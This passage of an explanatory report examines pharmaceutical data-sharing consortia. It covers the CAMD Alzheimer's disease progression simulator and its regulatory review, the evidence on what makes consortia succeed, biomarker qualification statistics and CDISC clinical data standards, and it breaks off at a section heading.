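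ln[S / (70 − S)] = a + bt

Here t is time in years, a sets the starting score and b is the slope, or rate of decline. Solving for the score gives:

S = 70 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Suppose a patient starts with a score of 25 and has a slope of 0.2 a year. The starting logit is ln(25/45), or about −0.59. After 18 months it has risen by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, to about −0.29, which corresponds to a score of 30. If a drug halves the slope to 0.1, the logit rises by only 0.15 and the score reaches about 27.5, so the patient declines by 2.5 points less.

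The same slope produces different rates of decline at different stages. With a slope of 0.2, a patient at 10 points gets worse by about 1.7 points a year, and a patient at 35 points by about 3.5. The modellers also let the slope depend on how ill a patient was at the start, as measured by the MMSE, on which lower scores are worse. Rogers and colleagues estimated that men without the ApoE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's, would decline over one year by about 1.7 points if they started with an MMSE score of 26, 4.5 points if they started at 21 and 7.1 points if they started at 16. The estimate for the mildest group was uncertain enough to be compatible with no decline.

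Age, sex and genes made smaller differences. Men declined slightly faster than women, and 69-year-olds lost almost a point a year more than 80-year-olds. Patients with two copies of ApoE4 declined faster, but one copy made almost no difference. The EMA's advisers asked whether this was plausible, and CAMD replied that it had too few patients to examine every combination of gene variants.

Real scores scatter around the curve, and modelling that scatter with the usual bell-shaped distribution could give a simulated patient a score below 0 or above 70. The modellers therefore used a beta distribution for S/70, which keeps it between 0 and 1. An early version of the model, in *A Longitudinal Dose-response Model for the Progression of Alzheimers Disease*, gives the variance as θ(1 − θ)/(τ + 1), where θ is the expected value of S/70 and a larger τ means less scatter. The scatter shrinks as patients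 approach either end of the scale, where scores have less room to vary.

### Placebo and dropout

Patients who receive a placebo often improve for a while before their decline resumes, so a graph of their average scores looks like a hockey stick. The improvement might come from hope, extra attention or practice at the tests. The model represents it with a Bateman function, which is the difference between two fading exponentials:

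Improvement = A(e^−pt − e^−qt), where q is larger than p

The improvement starts at zero because the two terms cancel out. It grows as the faster term fades, then disappears as the slower one fades. With invented rates of p = 0.05 and q = 0.3 a week, it would peak after about seven weeks and fall to roughly an eighth of its peak after a year. A company that ended its trial at the peak could mistake the improvement for a lasting one unless it had a placebo group.

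The model also simulates when patients leave a trial. In the early version, dropout times follow an exponential distribution, so a patient who remains has the same chance of leaving each week. That chance depends on the patient's starting MMSE score and differs between trials. The final version also includes age. It predicts that about 33 percent of typical patients will drop out within 78 weeks. At a constant rate, that is about 0.5 percent of the remaining patients each week.

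### Shifting the curve or slowing it

All the drugs in the published trials treated symptoms. Drugs such as donepezil raise the level of a chemical messenger in the brain, and patients' scores improve within weeks, but their underlying decline continues at the same rate. In the model, such a drug shifts the whole curve. A disease-modifying drug would slow the decline, reducing the curve's slope, so its benefit would grow over time.

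The patient from the earlier example shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The table compares a drug that halves the slope with one that quickly lowers the score by 2.5 points and maintains that reduction.

| Months | No drug | Slope halved | Score shifted by 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 24.1 |
| 12 | 28.3 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| 18 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

At 18 months, patients on the two drugs have the same score, although only one drug has slowed the disease. Earlier measurements help to tell the drugs apart, as would following the patients for longer. The FDA and the EMA accepted this way of representing the two effects, but they also held that a company would need a matching change in a biomarker to claim that its drug modifies the disease.

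The modellers estimated the shift from dozens of trials, and their result for donepezil agreed with an independent review by the Cochrane Collaboration. But they had no data from a drug that slowed the disease, so the user has to assume the size of that effect. A company can use the tool to calculate how many patients it needs if its drug halves the rate of decline, but not to estimate whether the drug is likely to do so.

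Much of this structure predated CAMD. Slides from Metrum Research Group's *Combining Summary- and Patient- level Data* (2011) trace its basic components to a 1992 study of the drug tacrine. Metrum, a modelling consultancy, built the model with scientists from Pfizer and C-Path. Their main technical advance was a Bayesian method for fitting the model to individual records and published averages at the same time.

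### Testing the model on a hidden trial

At an April 2010 meeting, FDA staff asked CAMD to test its model on data the modellers had not seen. The coalition randomly chose one of its larger and longer company trials, study 1014, and hid the 639 patients' scores. The modellers received only the patients' characteristics, such as age and starting MMSE score, and used them to predict the range of ADAS-Cog scores over time.

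The model passed because the observed results fell within its 90 percent prediction intervals, though at the low end. It had overestimated the patients' starting scores, and the patients worsened by only about 3 points in 78 weeks, less than in comparable trials. CAMD argued that the model had correctly placed the result in the low range of possible outcomes. That is fair, but the intervals were wide because trials differ so much, which made the results more likely to fall within them.

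The EMA's advisers asked whether CAMD had carried out any independent validation besides this single test, and it had not. They also asked what would happen if the modellers held out each trial in turn. CAMD answered that adding study 1014 back had barely changed the estimates, and that it expected similar results with other trials. The advisers accepted this but recommended that the coalition test the model on more company data.

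### Running trials on a computer

To test a trial design, the tool creates imaginary patients, assigns them at random to the drug or placebo, and simulates their scores and dropouts. It then analyses the results as a company would analyse those of a real trial. For its submission to the EMA, CAMD repeated this 10,000 times for each design. A design's power is the share of simulated trials that detect the drug's effect. At 80 percent power, a trial has a one in five chance of missing an effect of the assumed size.

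In 2015, the developers published a comparison of two trial designs for a symptomatic drug that improves scores by 2.5 points after 24 weeks. In the parallel design, one group took the drug for 12 weeks and another took placebo. In the crossover design, each patient took both, for six weeks each, with a break in between. A crossover needs fewer patients because it compares each patient's results on the drug with their own results on placebo.

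| Design | Patients | Power, donepezil-like onset | Underestimate of effect | Power, onset half as fast | Underestimate of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week crossover | 60 (30 per arm) | 89% | About 17% | 81% | About 27% |
| 12-week parallel | 150 (75 per arm) | 82% | 7–8% | 79% | About 10% |

The crossover had more power with fewer than half the patients, but it underestimated the drug's effect by more because the drug takes time to work. In the model, the effect after t weeks is proportional to t/(t + h), where h is the time to reach half the maximum effect, 1.62 weeks for donepezil. By that formula, the drug reaches about 84 percent of its 24-week effect after six weeks and 94 percent after 12. This shortfall accounts for most of the bias in both designs.

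A company that only wants to know whether its drug has any effect might choose the crossover trial. If it needs to know how large the effect is, the parallel trial would be safer. The crossover is not quicker, since its two six-week periods and the three-week break between them take 15 weeks.

Slowing the disease is much harder to detect. In CAMD's simulations of 78-week parallel trials, power was about 85 percent with 400 patients per group if the drug halved the rate of decline, and with 600 per group if it reduced the rate by 40 percent. With 600 per group and a 5 percent reduction, power was about 17 percent. In the worked example, halving the rate of decline prevented a loss of 2.5 points over 18 months. That benefit is small compared with the differences between patients, whose changes in score over that period have a standard deviation of about 10.5 points in the model.

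CAMD also simulated a delayed-start trial, in which one group takes the drug throughout and the other switches from placebo to the drug after a year. If the drug only treats symptoms, the late starters should catch up, but if it slows the disease, they should stay behind. This design could give more direct evidence of slowing, but with less power. With 600 patients per group and a drug that halved the rate of decline, the 91-week delayed-start trial had 72 to 75 percent power, compared with 89 percent for the parallel design.

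CAMD's most useful finding may have been that companies' usual assumptions were too optimistic. Some had assumed that patients would decline by 6 points a year, that 25 percent would drop out within 78 weeks and that changes in score would have a standard deviation of 8 points. The model predicted that a patient with a starting MMSE score of 21 would decline by 4 to 5.5 points, and it put dropout at 33 percent and the standard deviation at 10.5 points. By the standard formula for sample size, the higher standard deviation alone would require about 70 percent more patients.

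Klaus Romero, who co-led the project for C-Path, overstated what the tool could do when he told Alzforum it ensured that "if a trial fails, it fails because the drug is flawed". A company can still choose the wrong dose, enrol patients who are too ill to benefit, or get an unrealistic sample size by entering an unrealistic estimate of its drug's effect.

### Three and a half years of review

CAMD first met the FDA about the project on 3 November 2009. It made its first formal submission on 22 November 2011, received the agency's comments in March 2012 and replied that August. It submitted the simulation tool itself on 14 January 2013. The FDA issued its decision on 12 June 2013, after its staff ran the software and reproduced CAMD's figures and tables.

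The letter calls the tool "fit-for-purpose" for designing trials in mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. It does not call the tool "qualified", a term that, according to Alzforum, the FDA reserved for biomarkers and for scales that patients complete. The finding meant that companies could use simulations to justify a trial's features, such as its length or number of patients, and to support a request to meet with the agency after early trials in patients.

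The FDA attached several caveats. It wanted the software to show its assumptions clearly, so that users could judge the results. It strongly suggested that before using the tool, each company update it with the latest information, including what the company knew about its own drug. It also noted that simulations might not settle how a company should design a trial and were meant to be one piece of evidence among several.

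The EMA's review took about as long. CAMD wrote to the agency in February 2010, met its advisers that September and submitted a full dossier in March 2013. After a public consultation, the EMA adopted its opinion on 19 September 2013. The agency qualified the model for describing cognitive changes in mild and moderate Alzheimer's disease and for helping to design trials.

The EMA was firmer than the FDA, saying that companies should continue to include control groups, with placebo where appropriate, and that it would not support using the model instead of trial data. This ruled out an idea on the FDA's 2006 list, which was to replace some control patients with records of past patients. CAMD's database could only help a company decide how many patients to enrol.

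The agency also warned that the model might become outdated, because the trials behind it had recruited particular kinds of patients, and both patients and their care would change. It encouraged CAMD to add biomarkers, measures of how well patients manage daily life, and data from people at an earlier stage of the disease. CAMD had considered measures of daily life, but the companies had used too many different ones.

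### Who used it

The tool was free, and CAMD offered training. By January 2022 it had 140 approved users, according to C-Path's *Addressing Critical Unmet Needs through the Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease*. That is a fair number for such a specialised product, but it does not show how many of those users designed a trial with the tool or how many worked for drug companies.

C-Path says that at a 2021 conference, a company it does not name combined results for its experimental drug with a disease model built on the coalition's control records. The drug targeted amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the company used the model to argue that removing amyloid and another protein, tau, was likely to slow cognitive decline. This is good evidence that the company valued the pooled records, but it was interpreting its drug's results, whereas the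 regulators had endorsed the tool for designing trials.

The EMA's opinion cites a 2012 conference presentation on using models to support decisions about a 5HT6 antagonist, another type of experimental Alzheimer's drug. Several of the tool's developers co-wrote it. So at least one drug programme was using this general approach before the regulators reached their decisions, although it is unclear from the title whether the programme used CAMD's model or changed its plans as a result.

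One obstacle to wider use was that researchers were turning to earlier stages of the disease. Amyloid plaques can appear up to 20 years before the first symptoms, and many developers wanted to treat people before they had dementia. The 2013 model was not valid for these patients, and it contained little of the biomarker data that companies needed to select them. The records that CAMD's members had pooled came from trials in people who already had dementia.

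### From CAMD to CPAD

C-Path later renamed the coalition the Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) and extended its work to earlier disease. It developed a second simulator for people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. The simulator uses brain scans that measure the volume of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The EMA had already qualified this measure for choosing patients for trials in this group.

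In January 2022, the consortium's collection had 38,894 patient records from 57 trials and observational studies. By November 2023 it had more than 100,000 records from 73 studies, as Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues (2025) reported in *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium*. They say that CPAD's success in developing tools for regulators motivates companies to share data. Most of them worked for C-Path, so they are hardly neutral, but companies and other researchers have clearly continued to contribute.

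The newer records include the biomarkers that the first model lacked. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe a project on tau-PET, a brain scan that shows deposits of tau. Studies use different tracers (the injected substances that make tau visible), so their measurements are hard to compare. CPAD tested two methods of putting them on a common scale. As of late 2023, it had only a draft plan for examining whether tau-PET could serve as a surrogate endpoint, which might allow the FDA to approve a drug sooner.

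Outside researchers can apply to use a much smaller collection. In July 2026, C-Path's *Critical Path For Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Database* listed 12,811 patients from 36 trials. That was about twice as many patients as in 2013, but about an eighth of the number of records CPAD held in 2023. The collection now includes some biomarker data and limited data from patients who received experimental treatments, which the companies had kept out of the original database.

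## What made the drug consortia productive, and where they fell short

The kidney and Alzheimer's projects both produced tools that regulators accepted. C-Path hosted both projects, the FDA advised them, and companies contributed data that revealed little about their products. Two successes can't show which of these features mattered, though, because consortia that failed may have had them too.

People who ran or studied drug consortia point to seven conditions for success. For each condition, the table lists the kind of evidence behind it and a question to ask about consortia in other industries.

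| Condition | What to check | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator takes part, and its acceptance is worth having | Can members do something with an accepted tool that they could not do before? | A comparison of applications; a survey; interviews; testimony |
| The deliverable is narrow | Has the consortium stated who will use the tool, and for which decision? | Regulators' reviews of applications and trials |
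| The convener is neutral | Does the host sell anything that competes with a member's product? | Interviews; testimony |
| The data already exist and reveal little about a product | Could members hand over data now without helping a rival? | Case histories; testimony |
| Members agree on a data format | Can analysts combine two members' files without guesswork? | Case histories; a survey |
| Members have settled the legal terms | Do they know who owns the data and who may see them? | Interviews; a survey; testimony |
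| Someone pays for project management | Does anyone work on the project full time? | Interviews; a survey |

### What a regulator adds

Regulators' involvement is the only condition supported by even a rough comparison. Hendrikse, Llinares Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*, reviewed the 77 procedures in which developers consulted the EMA about qualifying a biomarker between 2008 and 2020. Eighteen were follow-ups to earlier procedures, and four of those ended in qualification, compared with five of the other 59.

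The agency's advice may have helped the developers who came back, but developers with promising evidence were probably also more likely to return, and the numbers are small. Consortia and foundations started 15 of the 18 follow-ups, yet two of the four successes belonged to one company, Bristol-Myers Squibb. It wanted to use the biomarkers to select patients for trials of its own Alzheimer's drug, which it abandoned in 2012.

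Companies say they want to know early what a regulator will require. Lavezzari and Womack, who both worked for trade associations, surveyed the industry for *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (2015) and identified early agreement on the standard of evidence as a key factor in qualification.

How much a company values qualification depends on its alternatives. It can ask the EMA for advice on using a biomarker with one drug, without preparing the tool for its rivals to use. *Methodological Insights on Biomarker‐Based Patient Selection* cites evidence that companies rarely pursue public qualification, possibly because they prefer drug-specific advice.

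### A narrow promise, and a precise one

Regulators' records support the case for a narrow deliverable. *Identifying and overcoming challenges in the EMA's qualification of novel methodologies*, a review covering two years, lists an inadequately described context of use among the problems applicants faced.

A tool can have a clear purpose and still be too loosely defined. The EMA accepted low amyloid-beta combined with high tau in spinal fluid as a way to select Alzheimer's patients for trials, but did not define "low" or "high". Hendrikse and colleagues found that only six of the 28 trials that selected patients using these proteins used the accepted combination. Thirteen used a ratio of the two, which the EMA had discussed but not qualified, and their thresholds differed.

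The FDA leaves similar room for variation because it qualifies a biomarker, not the method of measuring it (*About Biomarkers and Qualification*). Two companies can therefore use the same qualified biomarker and still get results that are hard to compare.

### Inside the Biomarkers Consortium

The most detailed evidence on how to run a consortium comes from the Biomarkers Consortium, which the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) manages. It grew out of meetings in 2004 and 2005 between the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the FDA and the American drug industry's trade association, and it launched in 2006. Knight, Cutcher-Gershenfeld and Mittleman interviewed 36 of its senior leaders for *The Art of Managing Complex Collaborations* (2015).

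Each founding partner could veto any project for any reason. The two government agencies needed this right most because they could not take part in work that conflicted, or even appeared to conflict, with their public duties. Nobody had used the veto by 2015, but Knight and colleagues argue that it made the partnership possible because any project that went ahead had the support of all the founders. The veto may also have kept members from proposing projects that they expected someone to block, an effect that interviews would not reveal.

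The consortium's staff worked for the FNIH, outside both industry and government. They ran a process with defined stages, and at each stage the partners decided whether a project should continue. Knight and colleagues say many consortia concentrate on their vision and neglect this sort of process, which they call "often a fatal error".

Some problems were mundane. In an early project, scientists from the FDA and from companies asked whether they could consult colleagues at their own organisations. The confidentiality policy did not allow it, so the executive committee wrote a new agreement covering the member organisations as a whole. An industry member said his company had an internal forum that reviewed requests to join partnerships and had a protected budget for them. Without the forum, he said, the process "would be a real pain".

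The interviews also suggest that companies learned how regulators think, and that the FDA learned from companies about new science before it turned up in an application.

This testimony is useful, but it all comes from leaders of one consortium that survived, and Barbara Mittleman, one of the paper's three authors, used to run the NIH's programme for such partnerships. She and her co-authors mention that many other initiatives disbanded, but they did not interview the leaders of any of them. If the failed groups also had vetoes and independent staff, those features do not explain why the Biomarkers Consortium lasted. Most success stories about drug consortia have this problem, known as survivorship bias.

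The effect of a neutral convener is especially hard to test because so many consortia have one. *Consortia-pedia* (2013), a survey of more than 250 medical research consortia by FasterCures, a centre of the Milken Institute, found that most relied on an independent organisation to manage them. An article on C-Path's website, *Delivering regulatory impact from consortium-based projects*, calls a neutral facilitator a key element in the success of many consortia. It also cautions that setting up a consortium does not guarantee a result and that members must first agree on an objective, so a neutral convener may be necessary but is not enough.

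### Getting the data, and the signatures

In *Effective Data Sharing as a Conduit for Advancing Medical Product Development*, Karpen, White and colleagues at C-Path (2021) report that companies are reluctant to share data because rivals might see it and because a new analysis might uncover a safety problem or cast doubt on whether a drug works. Their suggested remedies include sharing only control arms and limiting which analyses are allowed. The Alzheimer's coalition limited sharing to control arms and obtained the records.

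Karpen and colleagues also distinguish sharing data from letting people look at them. Many companies allow outside researchers to view trial records but not to copy them. That may be enough to check a published result, but it is no use to a consortium, which has to combine records from several companies and send them to a regulator.

Existing data make a consortium's work easier but aren't strictly required. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative recruited its own volunteers, but few consortia could raise as much as its total budget, which had passed $150 million by 2017, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* (de Vrueh and Crommelin, 2017).

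Members do not always deliver the data they promise. FasterCures found that this was one of the main difficulties for consortia that depended on exchanging data. Even when everyone contributed, the work cost these consortia far more than they expected. Incompatible formats were part of the reason, as they were for the Alzheimer's coalition.

Almost all the consortia told FasterCures that negotiating intellectual property agreements had taken longer than planned, and some advised keeping money in reserve for legal fees. One solution was to give new members an agreement that other organisations had already accepted and refuse to renegotiate it.

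C-Path's staff recommend nearly the opposite for data. They say non-negotiable contracts put contributors off, and C-Path does better by negotiating with each one. A company might, for example, insist on reviewing publications before they appear or on capping its share of the combined database. But C-Path must be able to hold the data, combine them with other companies' records and send the result to regulators, though the contributor keeps ownership of its data.

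The two approaches are compatible if the standard contract covers membership and inventions and each company negotiates the terms for its own records. But separate negotiations take time and need someone to conduct them.

FasterCures found that many consortia relied on volunteers who already had full-time jobs, which made it hard to keep projects moving. Some therefore hired two paid managers, one who understood the science and another who enforced deadlines. Consortia also tried to recruit more than one senior supporter at each company, because when a sole supporter left, the remaining staff could forget why the company had joined.

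The evidence for these practical conditions is mostly people's accounts of what went wrong. I still give it some weight for the legal and managerial conditions, because people in consortia with very different aims made the same complaints.

### A shared measure of kidney size

Polycystic kidney disease is an inherited condition in which cysts gradually enlarge the kidneys. Some patients lose kidney function much faster than others, so a company testing a drug wants to enrol those who are likely to get worse during the trial. Patient groups started a consortium, managed by C-Path, to find a way to identify these patients.

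In October 2015, the EMA qualified total kidney volume for this purpose. The context of use combined a patient's kidney volume at the start of the trial with their age and estimated filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys clean the blood.

Hendrikse and colleagues later searched a public register and found eight relevant trials, four of which had started after the EMA's decision. Six of the eight selected patients by total kidney volume, with minimums from 500 to 1,200 millilitres, and three looked at how fast the kidneys were growing. The EMA had specified that volume be combined with the other factors, but none of the trials did this.

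Tolvaptan, the main drug for the disease, does not seem to have depended on the qualification either. It won European approval in May 2015, five months before the EMA qualified kidney volume. Its first large trial had already used kidney volume to select patients and to measure the drug's effect. The FDA approved the drug in 2018, after a second large trial whose main outcome was the decline in kidney function. Kidney volume was clearly useful to drug developers, but they were using it before the consortium got it qualified, and afterwards they used it in their own way.

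### Consortium fatigue

By the time the EMA reached that decision, people in the field had started to complain that there were too many consortia. FasterCures counted 51 new ones in 2012, up from a handful a year in the late 1990s. Forty-two of the consortia in its survey worked on cancer and 17 on Alzheimer's disease. Consortia were competing for the same experts, patients and money, and FasterCures reported a growing sense of "consortia fatigue".

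*The science of collaboration* (Koperniak, 2013), which summarised a paper by Magdalini Papadaki and Gigi Hirsch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that participants in consortia complained of redundancy, inefficiency and poor productivity. Companies were becoming more selective, and many employed "alliance managers" to check whether each partnership was worth its cost.

The existence of seventeen Alzheimer's consortia does not prove that they duplicated one another's work, since one might have been collecting brain scans while another designed trials. The kidney partnerships in the United States and Europe handled their overlap sensibly by working together on the same markers. Nobody in these accounts measured how much work was duplicated, so the complaint rests on participants' impressions.

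Papadaki and Hirsch still thought that the need for collaboration was "no longer in question". They saw a trend towards fewer, better coordinated projects. Their example was TransCelerate BioPharma, in which ten large drug companies chose a few shared priorities, such as common standards for judging whether a hospital is fit to run a trial. They also called for research into which kinds of collaboration work, which suggests that people had done little to test the model despite a decade of rapid growth.

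### Twenty-two qualified tools

The number of tools that regulators have accepted is easier to check, because the FDA publishes the total twice a year. The table compares the January figures (FDA, 2026) with the July figures reported in *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026). A clinical outcome assessment, such as a questionnaire, measures how a patient feels or functions.

| | 1 January 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
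|---|---|---|
| Qualified biomarkers | 11 | 11 |
| Qualified clinical outcome assessments | 8 | 10 |
| Qualified animal models | 1 | 1 |
| All qualified tools | 20 | 22 |
| Projects in development | 151 | 160 |

These totals cover every applicant, so consortia were responsible for only some of the 22. The biomarker programme began in 2007 and has qualified only 11 biomarkers in 19 years. FasterCures found that about a quarter of its 250 consortia, or more than 60, were working on biomarkers in 2013. Many of them never intended to apply to the FDA, but 11 is still strikingly few for so many consortia.

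Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined the biomarker programme in *Hurry Up and Wait*. They worked for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants more money for the programme, but they took their data from the FDA's public database. By July 2025, the agency had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight biomarkers, all through an older review process that Congress replaced in 2016. About half the projects had not got past the first stage, a letter of intent.

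Both the FDA and applicants contributed to the delays. The FDA took a median of six months to review a letter of intent, twice its target, and for the most recent projects the median was more than 13 months. Applicants then took a median of 32 months to write a plan for gathering the evidence, and the FDA took another 14 months to review it. Adding these medians gives a rough estimate of more than four years before an applicant submits the final evidence. The FDA's target for reviewing that evidence is another ten months, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *The Biomarker Qualification Program*.

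AIM-NASH, software that helps pathologists assess liver biopsies, recently qualified after five years, which fits this estimate. A participant in the project said it had been unclear what evidence the FDA would accept, and he blamed the agency's lack of dedicated staff for long gaps between stages, as reported in Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*. Company fees help fund the FDA's reviews of new drugs but not its biomarker programme.

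That complicates the first condition in the table, because a consortium needs a regulator that takes part and has enough staff to reply. C-Path's employees reported in 2021 that the FDA was participating in 45 partnerships, which is a lot of work for an agency whose main job is reviewing drugs.

### Did drugs do any better?

The FDA started the Critical Path Initiative because too many drugs were failing, so the obvious test of the consortia is whether fewer drugs fail now. There is very little evidence that they have reduced failures. Seventeen years after the FDA's white paper, Karpen and colleagues at C-Path wrote that costs were still high and success rates still low.

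This does not prove that the consortia failed. Success rates might have been even lower without them, and companies may have moved on to more difficult diseases. The consortia's effect is hard to judge because, as De Vrueh and Crommelin explain, a drug takes many years to develop and depends on many organisations, so its success or failure can seldom be attributed to one of them.

At workshops on how to judge two European partnerships, experts thought they could measure nine of ten proposed indicators of output, but only two of twelve indicators of outcome or impact. Evaluators therefore tend to count publications and databases, which are a poor guide to whether anyone made a better drug.

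An expert group reviewed the first nine projects of Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative, which together cost more than €200 million. The projects had produced over 550 publications, along with new animal models, biomarkers and collections of tissue samples. But the group treated new medicines, savings and lower failure rates as beyond the initiative's scope. That was realistic so soon after the projects ended, but the prospect of those benefits had justified the spending.

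By 2013, the Structural Genomics Consortium had released 1,195 three-dimensional protein structures for anyone to use. Its evaluators found the economic effects hard to estimate. The most impressive figure, a potential $1 billion saving in antibody research, came from a company that the consortium's work had helped to create.

De Vrueh worked for a Dutch organisation that manages partnerships, which makes the review's acknowledgement of the lack of evidence more persuasive. None of these evaluations compared drug trials that used a consortium's tool with similar trials that did not. Such a comparison would be a better study, but a difficult one, because companies that adopt new tools may also be better at designing trials.

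### How defenders reply

Supporters of consortia can fairly object that the FDA's count leaves out a lot of useful work. The 22 tools don't include the Alzheimer's simulator, because the FDA accepted it as "fit-for-purpose" through a different route, or markers that have only a Letter of Support. As Collins and colleagues point out, companies most often get a new biomarker accepted while developing a particular drug, without applying for qualification.

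This last point also weakens the case for consortia, because a company that can usually get what it needs through its own application has less reason to spend years on a tool for the whole industry. Collins and colleagues reply that some biomarkers need data from several companies. For example, tumour DNA in the blood might show whether a cancer drug is working, but no company has enough patients to prove that sort of claim for every drug.

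Defenders can also point out that drug developers use the tools. Hendrikse and colleagues found that every biomarker the EMA had qualified for clinical use appeared in at least two registered trials, and that brain scans for amyloid appeared in 120. Use in trials is better evidence than a count of publications. But some of the trials began before the EMA's decisions, and researchers might have used the scans anyway.

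Others accept that qualification is too slow but blame the regulator's process, not the consortia. Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* reports that a Friends of Cancer Research working group wants Congress to create a tiered system that matches the evidence required to the risk of relying on a biomarker. This might help with modest claims, such as using a marker to watch for side effects. It would help less with surrogate endpoints, because a mistake there could put an ineffective drug on the market.

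The FDA's qualification programme shows some signs of improvement. It qualified three biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018 (AgencyIQ, *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*), and five tools in total in the year to July 2026. One of the three biomarkers was bone mineral density, which became a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis (Moser, 2026, *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue*). The programme had never qualified a surrogate endpoint before that year. Companies may now be able to show that an osteoporosis drug works by measuring patients' bone density, without waiting to count fractures.

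## Common data formats in clinical trials and in AI evaluation

The Alzheimer's coalition had to put several companies' files into a common format, and the FDA had the same problem on a much larger scale. Woodcock and Woosley wrote in 2008 that the agency held the world's largest collection of animal test data with matching results from human trials. Most of it was useful only as documentation for the drug it came with, because each company organised its records in its own way. Reviewers could not easily check across hundreds of drugs whether a warning sign in rats had predicted harm in people.

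The agency had more success with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It worked with partners to create a standard digital format, asked companies to submit their recordings in it, and set up a warehouse to hold them. The warehouse soon had more than 500,000 recordings. Researchers at Duke University joined the FDA to analyse them, hoping to find better ways of spotting drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. But electrocardiograms are only one of the many kinds of measurement collected in a clinical trial.

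### What the standards specify

Since 1997, the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit, has developed data formats that cover whole trials. One of its standards covers the forms on which trial staff first record data, and another covers the files that statisticians analyse. The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) comes between them and sets out how a company should arrange its records when it sends them to a regulator. SDTM divides observations into interventions (such as doses of a drug), events (such as side effects) and findings (such as test results), and specifies which variables each type of record needs. CDISC also publishes lists of permitted terms for details such as a patient's sex, which trials have recorded in many different ways.

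At first SDTM mainly covered safety data, which trials of all diseases collect, and had no place for the memory tests used in Alzheimer's trials. The coalition noticed the gap when it began combining its members' records, and it asked CDISC for help, according to Alzforum's *New AD Data Standard*. CDISC published the first version of the Alzheimer's standard, its first standard for a particular disease, in 2011.

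Neville and colleagues describe how the developers produced the second version, which came out in 2013. Coalition scientists listed the kinds of data that Alzheimer's studies collect and compared their list with the data dictionaries of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). They removed duplicates and anything that CDISC already covered, which left 49 tables of data elements. Clinicians and data specialists then drew diagrams of how each measurement is made. The diagram for spinal fluid, for example, included the site of the puncture and the type of storage tube, because both can affect the result. Specialists, a CDISC council and the public reviewed the draft. The process took more than a year.

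Most of the trials used the same memory test, the ADAS-Cog. Neville and colleagues compared the forms of seven companies and found versions with 11, 12 and 13 items. (The coalition had told European regulators that there were 11, 13 or 14.) All seven began with word recall, but the order of the other items varied. According to *Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale-Cognitive CDISC Version Functional Test*, an entry in CISMeF's medical terminology catalogue, CDISC combined the items from many trial forms and from ADNI into a list of 15 tests. A company could therefore enter whichever items it had used.

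### Converting two records

In an invented example, two patients in different trials hear ten words and try to repeat them. Both take the test on the same day and remember four words, but the companies running their trials record the results differently.

| | Company A's file | Company B's file | Both after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | WRDRCL | Memory item 1 | Word recall |
| Score | 6 | 4 | 6 words forgotten |
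| Date | 03/04/2009 | Day 85 | 2009-03-04 |

A lower score on the ADAS-Cog is better, so an analyst who combined these files without converting them might conclude that Company B's patient had the better memory. To convert them, the analyst first gives the test its standard name. Company A counts the words a patient forgets, as the ADAS-Cog does, so its score stays at 6. Company B counts the words a patient remembers, so the analyst subtracts its score of 4 from 10 and also gets 6.

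The dates are harder to reconcile. Company A is American and puts the month first, so its date is 4 March, not 3 April. Company B counts days from the patient's first dose, on 10 December 2008. If that is day 1, day 85 is 4 March 2009.

The analyst had to find all this in manuals and dosing records because the entries don't include the information needed to interpret them. That is why data from an old trial becomes hard to convert once the people who ran it have left.

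Some differences can't be converted. If Company B had read out 12 words, its patient would have forgotten 8 of 12, which isn't equivalent to forgetting 6 of 10. Neville and colleagues warn against confusing a data standard with a protocol standard, which specifies how to take a measurement. A data standard can only record how people took it, so that analysts can select comparable results.

### From encouragement to requirement

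The FDA's drug centre had encouraged companies to use SDTM since 2004, but only about half of trial datasets followed it in 2010 and 2011, according to Alzforum. Companies with long-running programmes had a good reason to wait. Brian Corrigan of Pfizer, which helped develop the Alzheimer's standard, said converting all the data might not be worthwhile for a programme a week away from applying for approval.

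In December 2014 the FDA announced binding guidance, *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014). The guidance's 2021 edition explains that the law required the FDA to give companies at least 24 months' notice. The rule therefore applies to studies that started after 17 December 2016, according to the FDA's *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER*. That date is for applications to sell new drugs, generic drugs and biological products such as vaccines. For applications to begin testing a drug in people, the rule covers studies that started after 17 December 2017.

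Pink Sheet's *FDA Submission Clock Ticking For Standardized Electronic Study Data* reported that the FDA would refuse applications that did not comply with its data standards. But whether a clinical study had to comply depended on its start date, defined as the date the first enrolled patient gave informed consent. A trial that enrolled its first patient in 2015 was therefore exempt, however late it finished.

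Companies that follow the rule still record many things that the standard does not cover. Kamble (2026), in *A CDISC Implementation Maturity Model*, cites an analysis of 325 studies from 124 trial sponsors. The studies had between 1 and 618 non-standard variables each, with a median of 65.5, and sponsors had named only 44 percent of these variables in the recommended way. The analysis came from a company that makes software for checking such files and so had an interest in finding problems. Still, with that many extra variables, analysts must do a lot of manual work before they can combine trials, even when all the files conform to the standard.

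### What conversion costs

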